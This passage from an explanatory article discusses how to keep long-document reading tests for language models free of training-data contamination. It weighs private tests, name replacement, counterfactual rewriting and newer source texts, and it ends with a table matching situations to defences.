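The main drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. While preparing the new version, Spörer reviewed answers that the grading model had marked wrong, and corrected 82 reference answers. Of these, 67 were incomplete and 15 contained claims that the report didn't support. With a public test, any user could have reported these mistakes. The review could also miss errors in the reference answers that the models also made, because it started from answers that disagreed with the reference.

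Outsiders can inspect the format in NoCha's public sample, but they can't check the claims about the newer novels. It might be better to give a few independent reviewers the full test under an agreement not to share it, and to publish each set of questions once a new one has replaced it. Even then, anyone who tests a commercial model through the developer's servers sends the questions to the developer, which may train on them.

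### How altered tests age

An altered novel can enter training data as easily as the original. If a tester publishes the new version of *Mrs Dalloway* with its questions and answers, a later model may memorize that Martin Hale visits Harriet while she is sewing. The new names then no longer stop it from answering from memory. Publishing the replacement map makes this problem worse, because a model that has learned the map can connect Harriet with everything written about Clarissa.

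The tester could make a new map for each round of testing, much as SeedRG can generate new names for its short questions. Harriet would become Beatrice, and Martin Hale would become Arthur Finch. A model that answers "Martin Hale" would be wrong again. But if names are the answers to only 30 of 100 questions, the other 70 answers stay the same. Even for the 30, a model may remember that the visitor is the old suitor back from India and look for his new name in the text.

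Earlier results suggest that this remaining advantage can be large. Exposure still raised scores after Singh renamed the tables and fields in his programming tasks, and most of the gain in Opoku and Banahene's arithmetic experiment carried over to new wordings. Neither experiment used novels, but both kept the structure of the problem the same, just as a fresh map keeps a novel's plot and the questions the same.

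Fang and colleagues argue that counterfactual tests are harder to memorise. They trained four models on the original and rewritten versions of 2WikiMultihopQA, and the models' prediction errors during training were higher on the rewritten version. This shows that the false facts were harder to learn, but the models may still have learned them. Asking the trained models the questions without the documents would have tested this directly.

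Changing the facts in the book for each round of testing would protect more questions than changing the names. For example, Clarissa could mend a shawl in one version and a glove in the next. But this would take much more work, including checking every version. An easier precaution is to publish the replacement procedure and a sample, but keep the maps and altered books private. The tester should still repeat the closed-book run for every new model, with both the original and the altered names, because a later model may be able to answer questions from memory that earlier models could not.

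### Choosing a defence

Replacing names is enough when the model's remaining knowledge of the document can't help it much. The tester can show this by finding that the model rarely recognises the altered text, or that it recognises the text but does no better on questions it could answer from memory. Otherwise, the choice of another method depends mostly on what the answers look like and how long the test has to stay usable.

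| Situation | Suggested defence | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The closed-book score is close to what guessing and general knowledge would give, and the model doesn't recognise the document | None, or name replacement as a precaution | The full text may still prompt some recall |
| Most answers are names, and the model rarely recognises the altered document | Name replacement is enough | New names can add difficulty, so the tester still needs unexposed documents for comparison |
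| The model recognises a famous novel despite the new names | A novel published after the model's cutoff | The novel ages, and its replacement may be easier or harder |
| The answers are objects, places or other details stated in a few sentences | Counterfactual rewriting with ordinary false answers | Other passages may contradict the change |
| The questions ask for amounts in a company filing | Name replacement, with all amounts rescaled | Percentages and the order of events stay the same |
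| The questions concern the results of a research paper | A paper published after the cutoff | Earlier papers may give away the method or likely result |
| The test needs many simple questions and frequent updates | Facts that changed after the cutoff, collected by a program | Outdated knowledge can cause errors |
| The task is to learn rules that no model could know | Invented material | Experts need many hours to write and check it |
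| The model may have seen the questions but not the document | New questions, kept private | Outsiders can't check the answers |
| The test has to last for years | Private questions on new documents, with regular replacements | Scores from different years are hard to compare |
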